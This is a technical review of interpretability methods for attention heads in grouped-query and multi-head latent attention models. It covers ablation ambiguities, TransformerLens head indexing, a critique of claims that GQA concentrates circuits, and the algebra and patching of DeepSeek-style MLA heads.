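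On LongBench, a collection of 21 long-text tasks, the labels held up well against controls with the same memory budget:

| Which groups keep the full cache | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 48.65 | 39.10 | 37.94 |
| The half with the lowest effective rank | 47.55 | 38.78 | 34.95 |
| A random half | 30.89 | 29.53 | 25.57 |
| The half with the highest effective rank | 23.31 | 21.45 | 23.52 |

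The size of $W_{QK}$ does not explain this. Ranking heads in Llama-3.1-8B by the matrix's overall norm gave 40.05, and ranking them by its largest singular value gave 39.59.

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the average with the lowest effective rank in each group barely changed the score (47.60), while using the highest lowered it to 45.82. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to groups in which one head with a diffuse spectrum hides retrieval heads. If they are right, some groups contain heads of both kinds, as in the example with Anna and Oslo, and a group label misdescribes some of their members. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most of the three models and has the largest groups, with seven query heads each. Coarser labels may be part of the reason, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

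The effective ranks are averaged only to meet the memory budget, so someone who wants to know what heads do can use the separate ranks from before that step. These are still only a hint about function. The LongBench scores show that the labels are useful for choosing what to keep in memory, but they do not show that each labelled head retrieves.

Yang and colleagues compute effective rank from $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK matrix at distance zero, which doesn't capture everything previous-token heads do. This seems to make little difference to their ranking of heads. When they included the RoPE rotation and averaged over distances of up to 128,000 tokens, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.98 or higher in all three models.

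Bento measures what the shortcut leaves out, which is how much RoPE changes $W_{QK}$ as distance grows. Its score $\rho$ is the squared size of that change, averaged over distances 1, 2, 4 and so on, divided by the squared size of $W_{QK}$ at distance zero. A low $\rho$ means that distance has little influence on the head's matching. Induction heads match on content wherever it occurs, so they should score low, and $\rho$ did correlate negatively with the induction score in four models (−0.55 to −0.74). In Mistral-7B, however, the ten strongest induction heads were spread over the lowest 30% of heads by $\rho$, so a low score narrows the search for induction heads but doesn't identify them.

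Mistral-7B uses GQA, and Bento's analysis counts each of its 1024 query heads as a separate observation. Heads in a group share a key matrix, so their scores are not independent. The reported p-values, all below $10^{-40}$, are therefore too small. Even with only one independent observation for each of the model's 256 KV heads, though, a correlation of −0.59 would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

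## What does a head ablation remove under grouped-query attention, and are its circuits more concentrated?

"Ablating head 5" is unambiguous in MHA, but under GQA it can mean removing either one query head or a KV head and every query head that shares it. Papers use the phrase for both. This ambiguity affects the claim that GQA models concentrate their circuits in fewer heads, which would make them easier to interpret. The main evidence for that claim almost certainly compares single heads in one family of models with groups of six or seven heads in another.

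### Four interventions called "ablating a head"

The simplest intervention zeroes one query head's output, $r^h$. This removes the term $W_O^h r^h$ from the layer's sum and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used this to find the heads in five Qwen and Gemma models that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They zeroed each query head at every position and measured how far the log-probability of the answer's first token fell. They then ran patching tests and discarded heads that mattered as much on control questions, such as what "IP" stands for. This left 1 to 9 heads per model, out of 128 to 1152.

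A researcher can also change only where a head attends, leaving its values and output matrix unchanged. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced attention patterns with uniform ones, or with the average pattern over a test set. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) edited the query-key weights of chosen heads in Pythia models. Pythia uses MHA, so each of these edits affects one head. Under GQA, heads in a group share a key matrix, so only edits to the query matrix or the attention pattern can be limited to one head.

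Blocking a single source token $j$ is a milder change to the pattern. The softmax spreads the blocked weight over the remaining tokens, and *PeekKV* derives the exact effect on the head's output:

$$\Delta r = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(r - v_j)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight the head gave to token $j$. Query heads in a group share $v_j$ but have different attention weights, so blocking the same token for all of them changes each head's output differently.

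Other researchers intervene on the KV head. Zeroing its values at every position makes all the query heads that share it output zero. Zeroing its keys makes all of those heads' attention scores zero, so each head attends equally to every token it can see and outputs the average of their values. If the model adds a constant bias to each key, zeroing only the key weight matrix leaves that bias in place, and under RoPE the bias can still favour some distances over others.

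Finally, a researcher can replace the outputs of all the query heads in a group, usually with their means. Replacing them with zeros at every position is identical to zeroing the KV head's values.

The two query heads from the Anna and Oslo example, which share one KV head, show how much the choice matters. Query head 1 copies the person and query head 2 suppresses the place, so both push the answer towards "Anna". The last column gives the layer's output in the person direction minus its output in the place direction.

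| Intervention | Query heads changed | Layer's output | Person minus place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.947, −0.947, 0) | 1.894 |
| Zero query head 1's output | 1 | (−0.018, −0.965, 0) | 0.947 |
| Make query head 1's pattern uniform | 1 | (0.316, −0.631, 0) | 0.947 |
| Zero the shared keys | Whole group | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Zero the shared values | Whole group | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Zero the outputs of the group | Whole group | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

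Query head 1 accounts for half of the difference, but ablating the KV head it reads removes the whole difference. Attributing that result to head 1 alone would double its apparent effect. Zeroing the keys matches zeroing the values here only because the two output matrices are exact opposites, so the two averages cancel. The group in this example has two query heads, compared with four in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B.

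Backup heads can hide the effect of a single ablation, so Kadir and colleagues ran a second search that ablates heads cumulatively, at each step adding the head whose removal does the most further damage. Ablating a KV head is also a joint ablation, but the architecture determines which heads are removed together.

### Knocking out a whole group

Some recent models shrink the KV cache further by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. To study how this affects retrieval, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (*Periodic Weak Spots*, 2026) trained small models modelled on the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, with 28 layers and 16 query heads per layer, and varied the number of KV heads. The models had to recall which human name went with which animal in a list of 64 pairs.

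For their "KV-head knockout", they average each query head's output at the last position over 24,000 calibration prompts. On 24,000 other prompts, they take every query head that reads the chosen KV head, replace its output with its mean just before the output matrix, and recompute everything that follows. Each query head needs its own mean because each has its own attention pattern.

In a model with 4 KV heads per layer, knocking out one replaces four of the layer's sixteen query-head vectors, or 512 numbers. With a single KV head, a knockout replaces all sixteen, which is everything the attention layer reads at that position. The knockout can then locate a layer but not a head within it. The same limit applies to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a large open-weight model with one KV head per layer, where Zhu and colleagues replaced each layer's entire attention output over the last 16 tokens.

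Despite its name, the knockout leaves the keys and values intact. In the small models, it tests whether the answer depends on what the group reads at the last position, but not what the same KV head supplies to earlier positions. Zhu and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy does not show that the KV head alone stores the answer. They did not compare each knockout with replacing an equal number of other query heads in the same layer, so a large drop could partly reflect how many heads they replaced.

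### How the software numbers the heads

Many head ablations are run with TransformerLens, an open-source library whose code for GQA layers appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026). The library stores one key matrix and one value matrix per KV head. When a user accesses `W_K` or `W_V`, it returns an expanded version with one copy of each matrix for every query head in its group. During a run, it computes keys and values once per KV head and copies them only when computing attention scores and weighted averages of the values.

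The result is that the same index means different things in different places. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero, index 5 refers to the following:

| Where the index goes | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Head outputs before the output matrix | Query head 5 |
| Expanded `W_K` or `W_V` | The matrix that query head 5 uses, which belongs to KV head 1 |
| Keys or values during a run, default setting | KV head 5, which query heads 20 to 23 read |
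| Keys or values during a run, "ungrouped" setting | Query head 5's own copy |

Suppose someone wants to remove query head 5 and zeroes index 5 of the values. With the default setting, the code runs without an error and removes query heads 20 to 23. With `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` on, the same code removes only query head 5. A comment in the code labels this axis "head_index" in both cases.

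Setting an entry of the expanded `W_K` to zero in TransformerLens leaves the model unchanged, because the library builds the expanded `W_K` afresh each time a user asks for it and the edit changes only a temporary copy. The ablation then appears to have no effect. When expanding, the library repeats each matrix in place (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on). Code that tiles the whole list instead (0, 1, 2, … 7, 0, 1 and so on) would pair query head 5 with KV head 5 rather than KV head 1.

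Dividing the width of the residual stream by the number of query heads usually gives the number of channels per head in MHA models, but it can give the wrong number in GQA models. Qwen3-0.6B has a width of 1024 and 16 query heads, which would suggest 64 channels each, but its heads have 128. Someone who assumed 64 and zeroed channels 320 to 383 to remove query head 5 would instead remove half of query head 2.

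### The case that GQA concentrates circuits

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. The study used TransformerLens and three tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI) uses unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the receiver. If John is giving Mary a mango, the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".
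- The induction task asks for the token that followed the current one earlier in a random sequence.
- Factual recall asks for completions such as the capital of France, from a set of 493 facts with one-token answers.

For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads, ablated them in order and counted the ablations needed to cause 80% damage. Factual recall has two versions, one using the facts that the tested model can recall and the other using only those that all three models in its family can recall.

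| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts its family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, the counts are 22 ablations against 6 for induction and 50 against 1 for shared facts. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task at all, so its induction result means little. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most damaging head to ablate for both IOI and factual recall was in layer 0, the first layer. The layer-0 ablation cut factual accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model, but by only 36.4% in the 0.5B model.

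Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts circuit concentration better than model size does, and that GQA makes large models easier to study. The study also found that the Qwen2.5 circuits were more stable. The same head ranked first for both sets of facts, while the top heads changed in the two larger Pythia models. The proposed reason is that all the query heads in a group share one set of values, which creates a bottleneck that MHA lacks.

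### Counting in query heads

This kind of bottleneck appears only if the experimenter ablates KV heads, and several details indicate that Venkatesh did. The paper describes the intervention as "value zeroing" and attributes the collapse of the 1.5B model to KV head 1. Its appendix explains that ablating one KV head removes a whole row of query heads.

The head numbers also support this. If every query head in a group gets the score of its KV head, the heads in that group tie and should appear next to each other in a sorted list. In each model, the top five IOI heads do fall within a single group. They are heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in the 0.5B model, 6 to 10 of layer 0 in the 1.5B model, and 1 to 5 of layer 0 in the 7B model. For factual recall, the top heads in the three models are numbers 7, 6 and 0 respectively, and each is the first query head in its group. Three heads picked at random,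 one from each model, would all be first in their groups about once in 294 tries.

One Qwen2.5 ablation therefore removes six or seven query heads, while one Pythia ablation removes one. The IOI contrast reverses when we count query heads, with 6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B against 2 for Pythia-1.4B, and 7 for Qwen2.5-7B against 3 for Pythia-6.9B.

For induction, it becomes unclear which model's circuit is more concentrated. Venkatesh appears to have ranked heads on this task by their attention weights, which differ between query heads in the same group, so the six entries for Qwen2.5-1.5B could belong to anywhere from one to six KV heads. Ablating them therefore removes between 6 and 36 of the model's 336 query heads (2% to 11%), compared with 22 of 384 (6%) in Pythia-1.4B.

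The two families still differ on shared facts. Six query heads are still far fewer than 50, and ablating every head in any single layer of Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-6.9B caused at most 30% damage. But the families were tested on different questions. The shared set has 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5, and Pythia was given sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5 was given a question-and-answer format. The choice of facts can matter a great deal. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the facts its family shares but only 4 on the larger set it knows itself. On that larger set, ablating layer 16 removed all of its accuracy, so an MHA model can have a single-layer bottleneck too.

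Other work on GQA models suggests less extreme concentration. Crosbie and Shutova had to ablate about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1024 query heads, not just one or two, to remove roughly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on repeated letters. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveyed all 208 query heads of Gemma-2-2B and found induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 among the fifteen most context-sensitive heads. The survey measured attention rather than the effect of removing heads, so some of these heads may matter little to the model's answer.

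### What damage at layer 0 means

Ablating a layer-0 head can break a task even if the head isn't part of the circuit for that task. All later layers build on layer 0's output, so removing much of its attention may give them inputs unlike any in training.

The Qwen2.5 results fit this explanation. Ablating KV head 1 of layer 0 in the 1.5B model did the most damage to both IOI and factual recall, as did ablating KV head 0 of layer 0 in the 7B model. Tracking names in a sentence and recalling the capital of France have little in common beyond the need to read the prompt. General damage would also explain the stability across fact sets, since a component that every prompt needs will rank first whichever facts one tests. It cannot explain every result, because the top IOI head of the 0.5B model is in the last layer and the larger models' strongest induction heads are in the middle and later layers.

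Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in whether a layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention heads. In Qwen2.5 it does, whereas Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input. Zeroing layer-0 attention therefore changes the first MLP's input in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia, regardless of the number of KV heads.

Ablating early-layer heads also damages classic MHA models. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* identified five heads in a word-copying test on GPT-2 small, though without robust evidence that they were specific to the task. Four of the five were in the first two layers.

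As a control for IOI, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that zeroing values is not always harmful, but it doesn't show that the layer-0 head is specific to the task. A better control would be another KV head in layer 0. Researchers could also use the cross-task test from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which ablates the circuit found for one task and measures accuracy on the others. Patching in the group's outputs from a prompt with the two names swapped would help too, because it keeps the processing that both prompts need intact and changes only the information about the names.

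### Loose ends in the numbers

For IOI, Venkatesh scored each head on only 20 sentences. Ablating the top head in each of the three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, lowered the logit difference by 0.772, 1.860 and 0.948. A separate check of the same heads implies drops of 0.535, 2.398 and 0.709. Errors of this size would not hide a component that reverses the model's answer, but they could put Pythia's many small contributors in the wrong order, which would increase the number of ablations needed to reach 80%.

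For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh reports one ablation in the table but both one and eight in the text. Venkatesh also reports 12.7% accuracy after ablating layers 0 and 4 together. The model knew 267 of the 493 facts (54%), so if 12.7% is an absolute figure, ablating both layers caused about 77% damage. A single ablation is then unlikely to have caused 80% damage, which favours the figure of eight.

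The paper's claim of a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends partly on this number. If the table is right, all three models break with one ablation and only the location changes. Either way, three model sizes are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

A similar problem affects the 97.2% drop in the 1.5B model. The text attributes it to one KV head, which would be six query heads, but the table's caption attributes it to all twelve heads in layer 0.

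### The experiment that would decide

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and proposes training matched models with and without GQA. The models in such an experiment would differ only in the number of KV heads, with several random seeds for each. The experiment would ablate single query heads in every model, then groups of heads of equal size. In the MHA model, sets of, say, four neighbouring heads would be treated as KV groups.

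If GQA concentrates circuits, ablating fewer single query heads should be enough to cause 80% damage in the GQA model. If the apparent concentration comes from the unit of ablation, the two models should require similar numbers of single-head ablations, and similar numbers of group ablations. The comparison should measure damage in log-probability, on both the target task and unrelated tasks.

In the closest existing experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained three models without cache merging that had the same design and training except for the number of KV heads, which was 1, 4 or 8. They did not train an MHA version with 16 KV heads or count how many heads must be removed to cause a given amount of damage. In the model with one KV head, knockouts of several different layers caused large losses, so even the most extreme sharing did not reduce retrieval to a single bottleneck at the last position.

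These models had similar prediction errors (2.466, 2.448 and 2.437) but recalled 18.8%, 47.1% and 61.1% of the names, respectively. A model that barely does a task may break more easily for that reason alone, so the comparison needs tasks on which both models do equally well. Recall also varied with the random seed, from 32.1% to 56.1% across four otherwise identical copies of one cache-merging model.

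Jin and colleagues' conversion of LLaMA2-7B to GQA allows a test that takes less compute. One could count the heads needed for each task before and after the merge. The control would be a copy of the original model given the same further training.

### Fewer values to read

GQA does make it simpler to analyze values. All the query heads in a group read the same values, so a finding about what those values contain holds for every head in the group. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an advantage in studying models that take both images and text. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 query heads and 4 KV heads, which leaves 112 sets of values to examine instead of 784.

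They tested how well the values stored for an image support tasks such as outlining an object or matching points between two pictures. The best KV head scored 46.1 on point matching, compared with 36.9 for the image representation that enters the language model, so the language model had added something useful. Performance on object outlining peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell.

The information in the values is still only an upper limit on what the model uses. On 33.3% of questions about artistic style, an image's values yielded the right answer but the model gave a wrong one. There are still 784 query heads, and each one's attention pattern and output matrix determine what it adds to the residual stream.

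Liu and colleagues also found that 42 of the 112 KV heads had image keys that hardly changed from one picture to the next, 14 of them in the last ten layers. When they blocked text tokens from attending to the image through those 14 heads, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 81.2 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not there. Blocking such heads in early layers lowered accuracy. Blocking 14 KV heads changes the attention patterns of 98 query heads, so the gain could come from a few of them. Finding out which would require blocking the image for one query head at a time.

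## What becomes of a head under multi-head latent attention?

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short compressed vector per token, the latent vector, and every head computes its own keys and values from it. Heads in a GQA group share the same keys and values, while MLA heads can all have different ones. An MLA head still has its own attention pattern, QK circuit and OV circuit, but it reads each token through the shared latent vector instead of directly from the residual stream. Its QK circuit also has two parts, because MLA computes position separately from content.

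### From the stream to keys and values

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations and sizes for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, 61 layers, a residual stream 7168 wide and 128 heads per layer. For the token at position $j$, each attention layer does the following:

1. A down-projection matrix turns the stream vector into a latent vector of 512 numbers.
2. A normalisation step (RMSNorm) divides the latent vector by its root-mean-square size, $\rho_j$.
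3. For each head, one up-projection matrix turns the normalised latent vector into a content key of 128 numbers, and another turns it into a value of 128 numbers.
4. A separate matrix reads the stream directly and produces a single key of 64 numbers. RoPE rotates this key, and all 128 heads use it.

In symbols, with the learned gains and constant scale factors of step 2 folded into the neighbouring matrices,

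$$\hat c_j = \frac{W_{DKV}\,x_j}{\rho_j},\qquad k_j^{h} = W_{UK}^{h}\,\hat c_j,\qquad v_j^{h} = W_{UV}^{h}\,\hat c_j,\qquad k_j^{R} = R_j\,W_{KR}\,x_j$$

DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its queries. They pass through a latent vector of 1536 numbers, which the model normalises by its own size $\rho_i^Q$, and each head computes a content query and a RoPE query from it:

$$\hat c_i^{Q} = \frac{W_{DQ}\,x_i}{\rho_i^{Q}},\qquad q_i^{h} = W_{UQ}^{h}\,\hat c_i^{Q},\qquad q_i^{R,h} = R_i\,W_{QR}^{h}\,\hat c_i^{Q}$$

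| Matrix | Shape | One per head? |
|---|---|---|
| Down-projection for keys and values, $W_{DKV}$ | 512 × 7168 | No |
| RoPE key, $W_{KR}$ | 64 × 7168 | No |
| Down-projection for queries, $W_{DQ}$ | 1536 × 7168 | No |
| Content key, $W_{UK}^h$ | 128 × 512 | Yes |
| Value, $W_{UV}^h$ | 128 × 512 | Yes |
| Content query, $W_{UQ}^h$ | 128 × 1536 | Yes |
| RoPE query, $W_{QR}^h$ | 64 × 1536 | Yes |
| Output, $W_O^h$ | 7168 × 128 | Yes |

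During generation the model must store only the latent vector and the RoPE key, which come to 576 numbers per token per layer. Separate keys and values for 128 heads of this size would need 32,768.

### The score splits into content and position

A head's full query is its content query followed by its RoPE query, and its full key is its content key followed by the RoPE key. The dot product of the two is therefore a sum:

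$$s_{ij}^{h} = \frac{q_i^{h}\cdot k_j^{h} \;+\; q_i^{R,h}\cdot k_j^{R}}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

Substituting the definitions gives one matrix for the content term and a family of matrices for the position term, one for each distance $\delta = j-i$:

$$W_{QK}^{h} = W_{DQ}^\top W_{UQ}^{h\top}\, W_{UK}^{h} W_{DKV},\qquad W_{\text{pos}}^{h}(\delta) = W_{DQ}^\top W_{QR}^{h\top}\, R_\delta\, W_{KR}$$

$$s_{ij}^{h} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{192}\;\rho_i^{Q}}\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}^{h}\,x_j}{\rho_j} \;+\; x_i^\top W_{\text{pos}}^{h}(j-i)\,x_j\right)$$

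The content matrix contains no rotation, so it is the same at every distance, like the QK circuit that Elhage and colleagues defined for models without RoPE. Its rank is at most 128. Researchers can compute it, take its singular values or use it in a composition score without choosing a distance, as they must for an ordinary RoPE head. The position term has rank at most 64 and behaves like a small, separate RoPE head.

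DeepSeek also kept this split when it extended the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It applied YaRN, a technique that adjusts RoPE, only to the shared RoPE key. The further training at longer lengths could still change the content weights.

The content and position terms add before the softmax, so each attention weight is proportional to a content factor times a position factor. A simple test of what a head relies on is to recompute its attention pattern without one of the terms. An induction head should keep most of its pattern without the position term, while a previous-token head should lose its pattern.

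The labels "content" and "position" are slightly inexact. The position term also depends on $x_i$ and $x_j$, and its slowest-turning pairs of dimensions hardly change over short distances, so a head can use it to match content as well. The content term can also depend on position, because earlier layers may have written positional information into the residual stream. The algebra guarantees only that the content matrix itself does not change with distance.

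The normalisation divides the content term by $\rho_j$ but leaves the position term unchanged, so the balance between the two varies from token to token. A researcher reading circuits from weights therefore also needs the values of $\rho_j$ from a real run to determine how much a head relies on each term.

The OV circuit has no position term:

$$\text{out}_i^{h} = \sum_{j\le i}\frac{A_{ij}^{h}}{\rho_j}\;W_{OV}^{h}\,x_j,\qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h}\,W_{UV}^{h}\,W_{DKV}$$

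A researcher has to freeze $\rho_j$ along with the attention pattern to make the head linear in the stream, as with layer normalisation. The eigenvalue test for copying stays the same, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of an eigenvalue.

### 512 directions for 128 heads

Every content key and every value in a layer depends on the stream only through $W_{DKV}$, which has 512 rows. All 128 heads therefore read from the same 512 of 7168 directions. This is a fourteenth of the stream, compared with a quarter for the keys of a GQA layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Even with the 64 rows of the RoPE key included, at least 6592 directions have no effect on a token's keys and values, apart from the overall rescaling by layer normalisation.

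Keys and values also share these directions, whereas GQA has separate key and value matrices. If the latent vector leaves out a feature, no head can copy it, and heads can use it to choose where to attend only if the RoPE key carries it.

Heads have more freedom within the 512 directions than they do in a GQA group. Each head can match on up to 128 of these directions and copy from up to 128. Two MLA heads with identical attention patterns can still carry different information, as in MHA, if the latent vector contains it.

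The bottleneck also affects composition. For a head $h_1$ in one layer and a head $h_2$ in a later one, the product behind the content K-composition score contains

$$W_{UK}^{h_2}\,\big[\,W_{DKV}\,W_O^{h_1}\,\big]\,W_{UV}^{h_1}$$

where $W_{DKV}$ belongs to the later layer. Replacing $W_{UK}^{h_2}$ with $W_{UV}^{h_2}$ gives the V-composition product, with the same bracket. There are 16,384 pairs of heads between two layers of DeepSeek-V3 but only 128 brackets. If one is zero, no later head can compose with that earlier head through its content keys or its values. Q-composition has a similar bracket, $W_{DQ}W_O^{h_1}$, which GQA would not share between heads.

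For induction, once a previous-token head's output reaches a later layer's latent vector, all 128 heads in that layer have access to the fact that the preceding token was *copper*. Several high composition scores in that layer are again weaker evidence than they look, and a random baseline should use one down-projection shared by all the heads.

MLA also changes which comparisons between heads make sense. RoPE does not act on the content keys, so we can again change the basis of each head's content queries and keys freely without affecting the model's behaviour. Raw similarity between two heads' content keys is therefore as meaningless as in MHA without RoPE. It is better to compare heads in the latent space, where the normalisation means that only rotations and reflections leave the model's behaviour unchanged. These preserve angles, so if we express each head's query in latent coordinates,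 as $W_{UK}^{h\top} q_i^h$, the angle between two heads' queries does not depend on the choice of basis.

### The form that inference software runs

Those latent coordinates are also what makes MLA fast. Computing 128 keys and 128 values for every stored token would cost a lot of arithmetic, and the model can avoid it by moving the up-projections to the other side of the product. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, write out this "absorbed" form and the expanded form, and show that they give identical attention weights and outputs in exact arithmetic. The absorbed form relies on two identities:

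$$q_i^{h}\cdot\big(W_{UK}^{h}\hat c_j\big) = \big(W_{UK}^{h\top}q_i^{h}\big)\cdot\hat c_j,\qquad \sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\,W_{UV}^{h}\hat c_j = W_{UV}^{h}\sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\,\hat c_j$$

Each head transforms its query once and compares it directly with the stored latent vectors. It averages the latent vectors, then applies its value matrix once to the result.

This trick is the reason for the separate RoPE key. *Grouped Value Attention* (Tripathi, Kumar and Khan, 2026) shows that if RoPE acted on the reconstructed keys, the rotation $R_{j-i}$ would sit between the query and $W_{UK}^h$, so the transformed query would have to be different for every stored token. With the rotation in a separate key, $W_{UK}^h$ can still be absorbed into the query.

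| In one layer of DeepSeek-V3 | Expanded form | Absorbed form |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at one token | 128 vectors of 192 numbers | One vector of 576 numbers |
| Values at one token | 128 vectors of 128 numbers | One vector of 512 numbers, also part of the key |
| One head's query | 192 numbers | 576 numbers |
| One head's attention pattern | The same in both | The same in both |
| One head's weighted average | 128 numbers | 512 numbers, until the code applies $W_{UV}^h$ |

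The heads have different keys and values, but the absorbed form moves those differences into their queries and outputs and never computes per-head keys. An interpretability tool that hooks the keys therefore finds only one key per token, and could easily misclassify the layer as multi-query attention, with all 128 query heads in one KV group. Zeroing that single "KV head" removes everything the layer reads through the latent vector. Code that recomputes scores must still divide by $\sqrt{192}$, not $\sqrt{576}$.

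The same model can also switch between forms. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which adds learned token selection to MLA, describes attention in which all query heads share each latent vector, as in the table's last column. But DeepSeek also implemented a mode with separate heads for short prompts, where it is faster. Before comparing activations from two runs, one should check that both used the same form.

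Recovering a per-head key takes one multiplication, $k_j^h = W_{UK}^h\hat c_j$. Ablating a whole head works as in MHA.

### Patching the latent vector or one head

Multi-head latent attention offers more places to apply activation patching. Replacing a token's latent vector with the one from another prompt changes the content keys and values of all 128 heads at once. Replacing one head's reconstructed key changes only where that head attends, and replacing its reconstructed value changes only what it copies.

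The Anna and Oslo example shows how different the results can be. We treat the first two coordinates of the stream as a latent vector and ignore normalisation, so "Anna" has $(1,0)$, "Oslo" has $(0,1)$ and the current token has $(0,0)$. Each head has its own up-projections, but here both heads multiply the latent vector by 4 to get the key and use the latent vector itself as the value. As before, head 1 copies the person and head 2 suppresses the place. We then patch the latent vector of another place name, $(0,1)$, into the position of "Anna". The numbers are outputs in the person direction minus outputs in the place direction.

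| Patched at "Anna" | Head 1 | Head 2 | Layer total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.947 | 0.947 | 1.894 |
| Head 1's key | 0 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Head 1's value | −0.982 | 0.947 | −0.035 |
| The latent vector | −0.667 | 0.991 | 0.324 |

Patching the latent vector has a smaller effect than patching head 1's value alone, even though it changes more of the model. The patched key makes head 1 attend less to the token whose value has changed, and head 2 finds and suppresses two place names instead of one. A small effect from a latent patch can therefore result from larger effects that partly cancel.

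Researchers can separate these effects by giving the patched latent vector $\hat c_j'$ only to the key matrices or only to the value matrices, for one head or for all of them. In the absorbed form, changing one head's scores for token $j$ is equivalent to patching its key, and adding $A_{ij}^h W_{UV}^h(\hat c_j' - \hat c_j)$ to its output before the output matrix is equivalent to patching its value.

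Patching a token's latent vector leaves its RoPE key unchanged. That key is also computed from the token's residual stream vector, so it may still carry up to 64 dimensions of information about the original token. Replacing everything a layer reads from a token therefore requires patching both. Each layer also computes its own latent vector, so later layers still read the original token from the residual stream, along with any changes made by the patched layer's heads.

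### Which heads handle position?

Every MLA head has access to position through a shared key, but not every head has to use it. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training six-layer models to classify the distance between two "trigger" words in a sequence, then zeroing one head at a time.

With ordinary RoPE attention, one head in the first layer handled nearly all the positional processing. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had little effect. With MLA, no single head was indispensable. The MLA model had learned the task, reaching 88.3% accuracy compared with 92.6% for ordinary RoPE.

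Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the position-free term in each MLA head, which stops the rotary signal from dominating. But the models they compare also differ in other ways, including whether keys and values are compressed. Testing a model with uncompressed heads and RoPE on only some dimensions of each head would help separate these causes. A cumulative ablation like that of Kadir and colleagues could also show whether work is spread across many heads or duplicated in two or three, which single-head ablation cannot do.

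Jha and Reagen (2025) analyzed weights instead of running ablations in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*. They trained 130-million-parameter models with MHA and with two versions of MLA, then compared the singular values of each layer's query-key matrix with those expected from random weights. The MHA model had 60 to 65 outlying values per layer, while the MLA version with a shared RoPE key, as in DeepSeek's design, had none.

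This provides little evidence about individual heads, because Jha and Reagen combined all the heads of a layer into one matrix. For the version with a shared RoPE key, they analysed only the position branch, so they did not compare content circuits. That branch's stable rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses, was the lowest of the three. They attribute this partly to the branch being a smaller matrix than its MHA counterpart.

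### Induction heads in a 114-million-parameter model

The most detailed head-level study of MLA is *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, July 2026). It analyses a model that the team pretrained on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model has 24 layers of 8 heads, and its latent vector has 128 numbers, a quarter of the residual stream's 512. DeepSeek-V3 compresses much more than this, relative to its width.

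They scored all 192 heads on 50 story passages of 64 tokens each. The five heads they classed as induction heads were all in layer 12, with scores from 0.194 to 0.250. Previous-token heads were much clearer, with top scores of 0.971, 0.953 and 0.948 in layers 3, 10 and 2. Even a 16-dimensional RoPE key is evidently enough for precise attention to the preceding token.

S and colleagues suggest that the shared latent vector forces induction heads into one layer, because keys and values both depend on it. The algebra supports part of this. Once a layer's latent vector contains information about preceding tokens, all the heads in that layer can use it, so induction heads might well cluster. But every layer has its own down-projection, so a second layer could learn to pass on the same information.

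The experiment also does not show that MLA caused the clustering. S and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model, from one random seed, and no MHA model for comparison. They instead compare their model with the MHA models of Olsson and colleagues, which had different sizes and training data.

The scores are also hard to interpret. The usual induction test uses repeated random tokens, whereas a 64-token passage from a story has few exact repeats, and a head may attend to the right token for some other reason. None of the five heads would pass the threshold of 0.3 that Crosbie and Shutova used, but the two tests are not comparable. The model may have more or fewer induction heads than these passages suggest. S and colleagues did not ablate the five heads.

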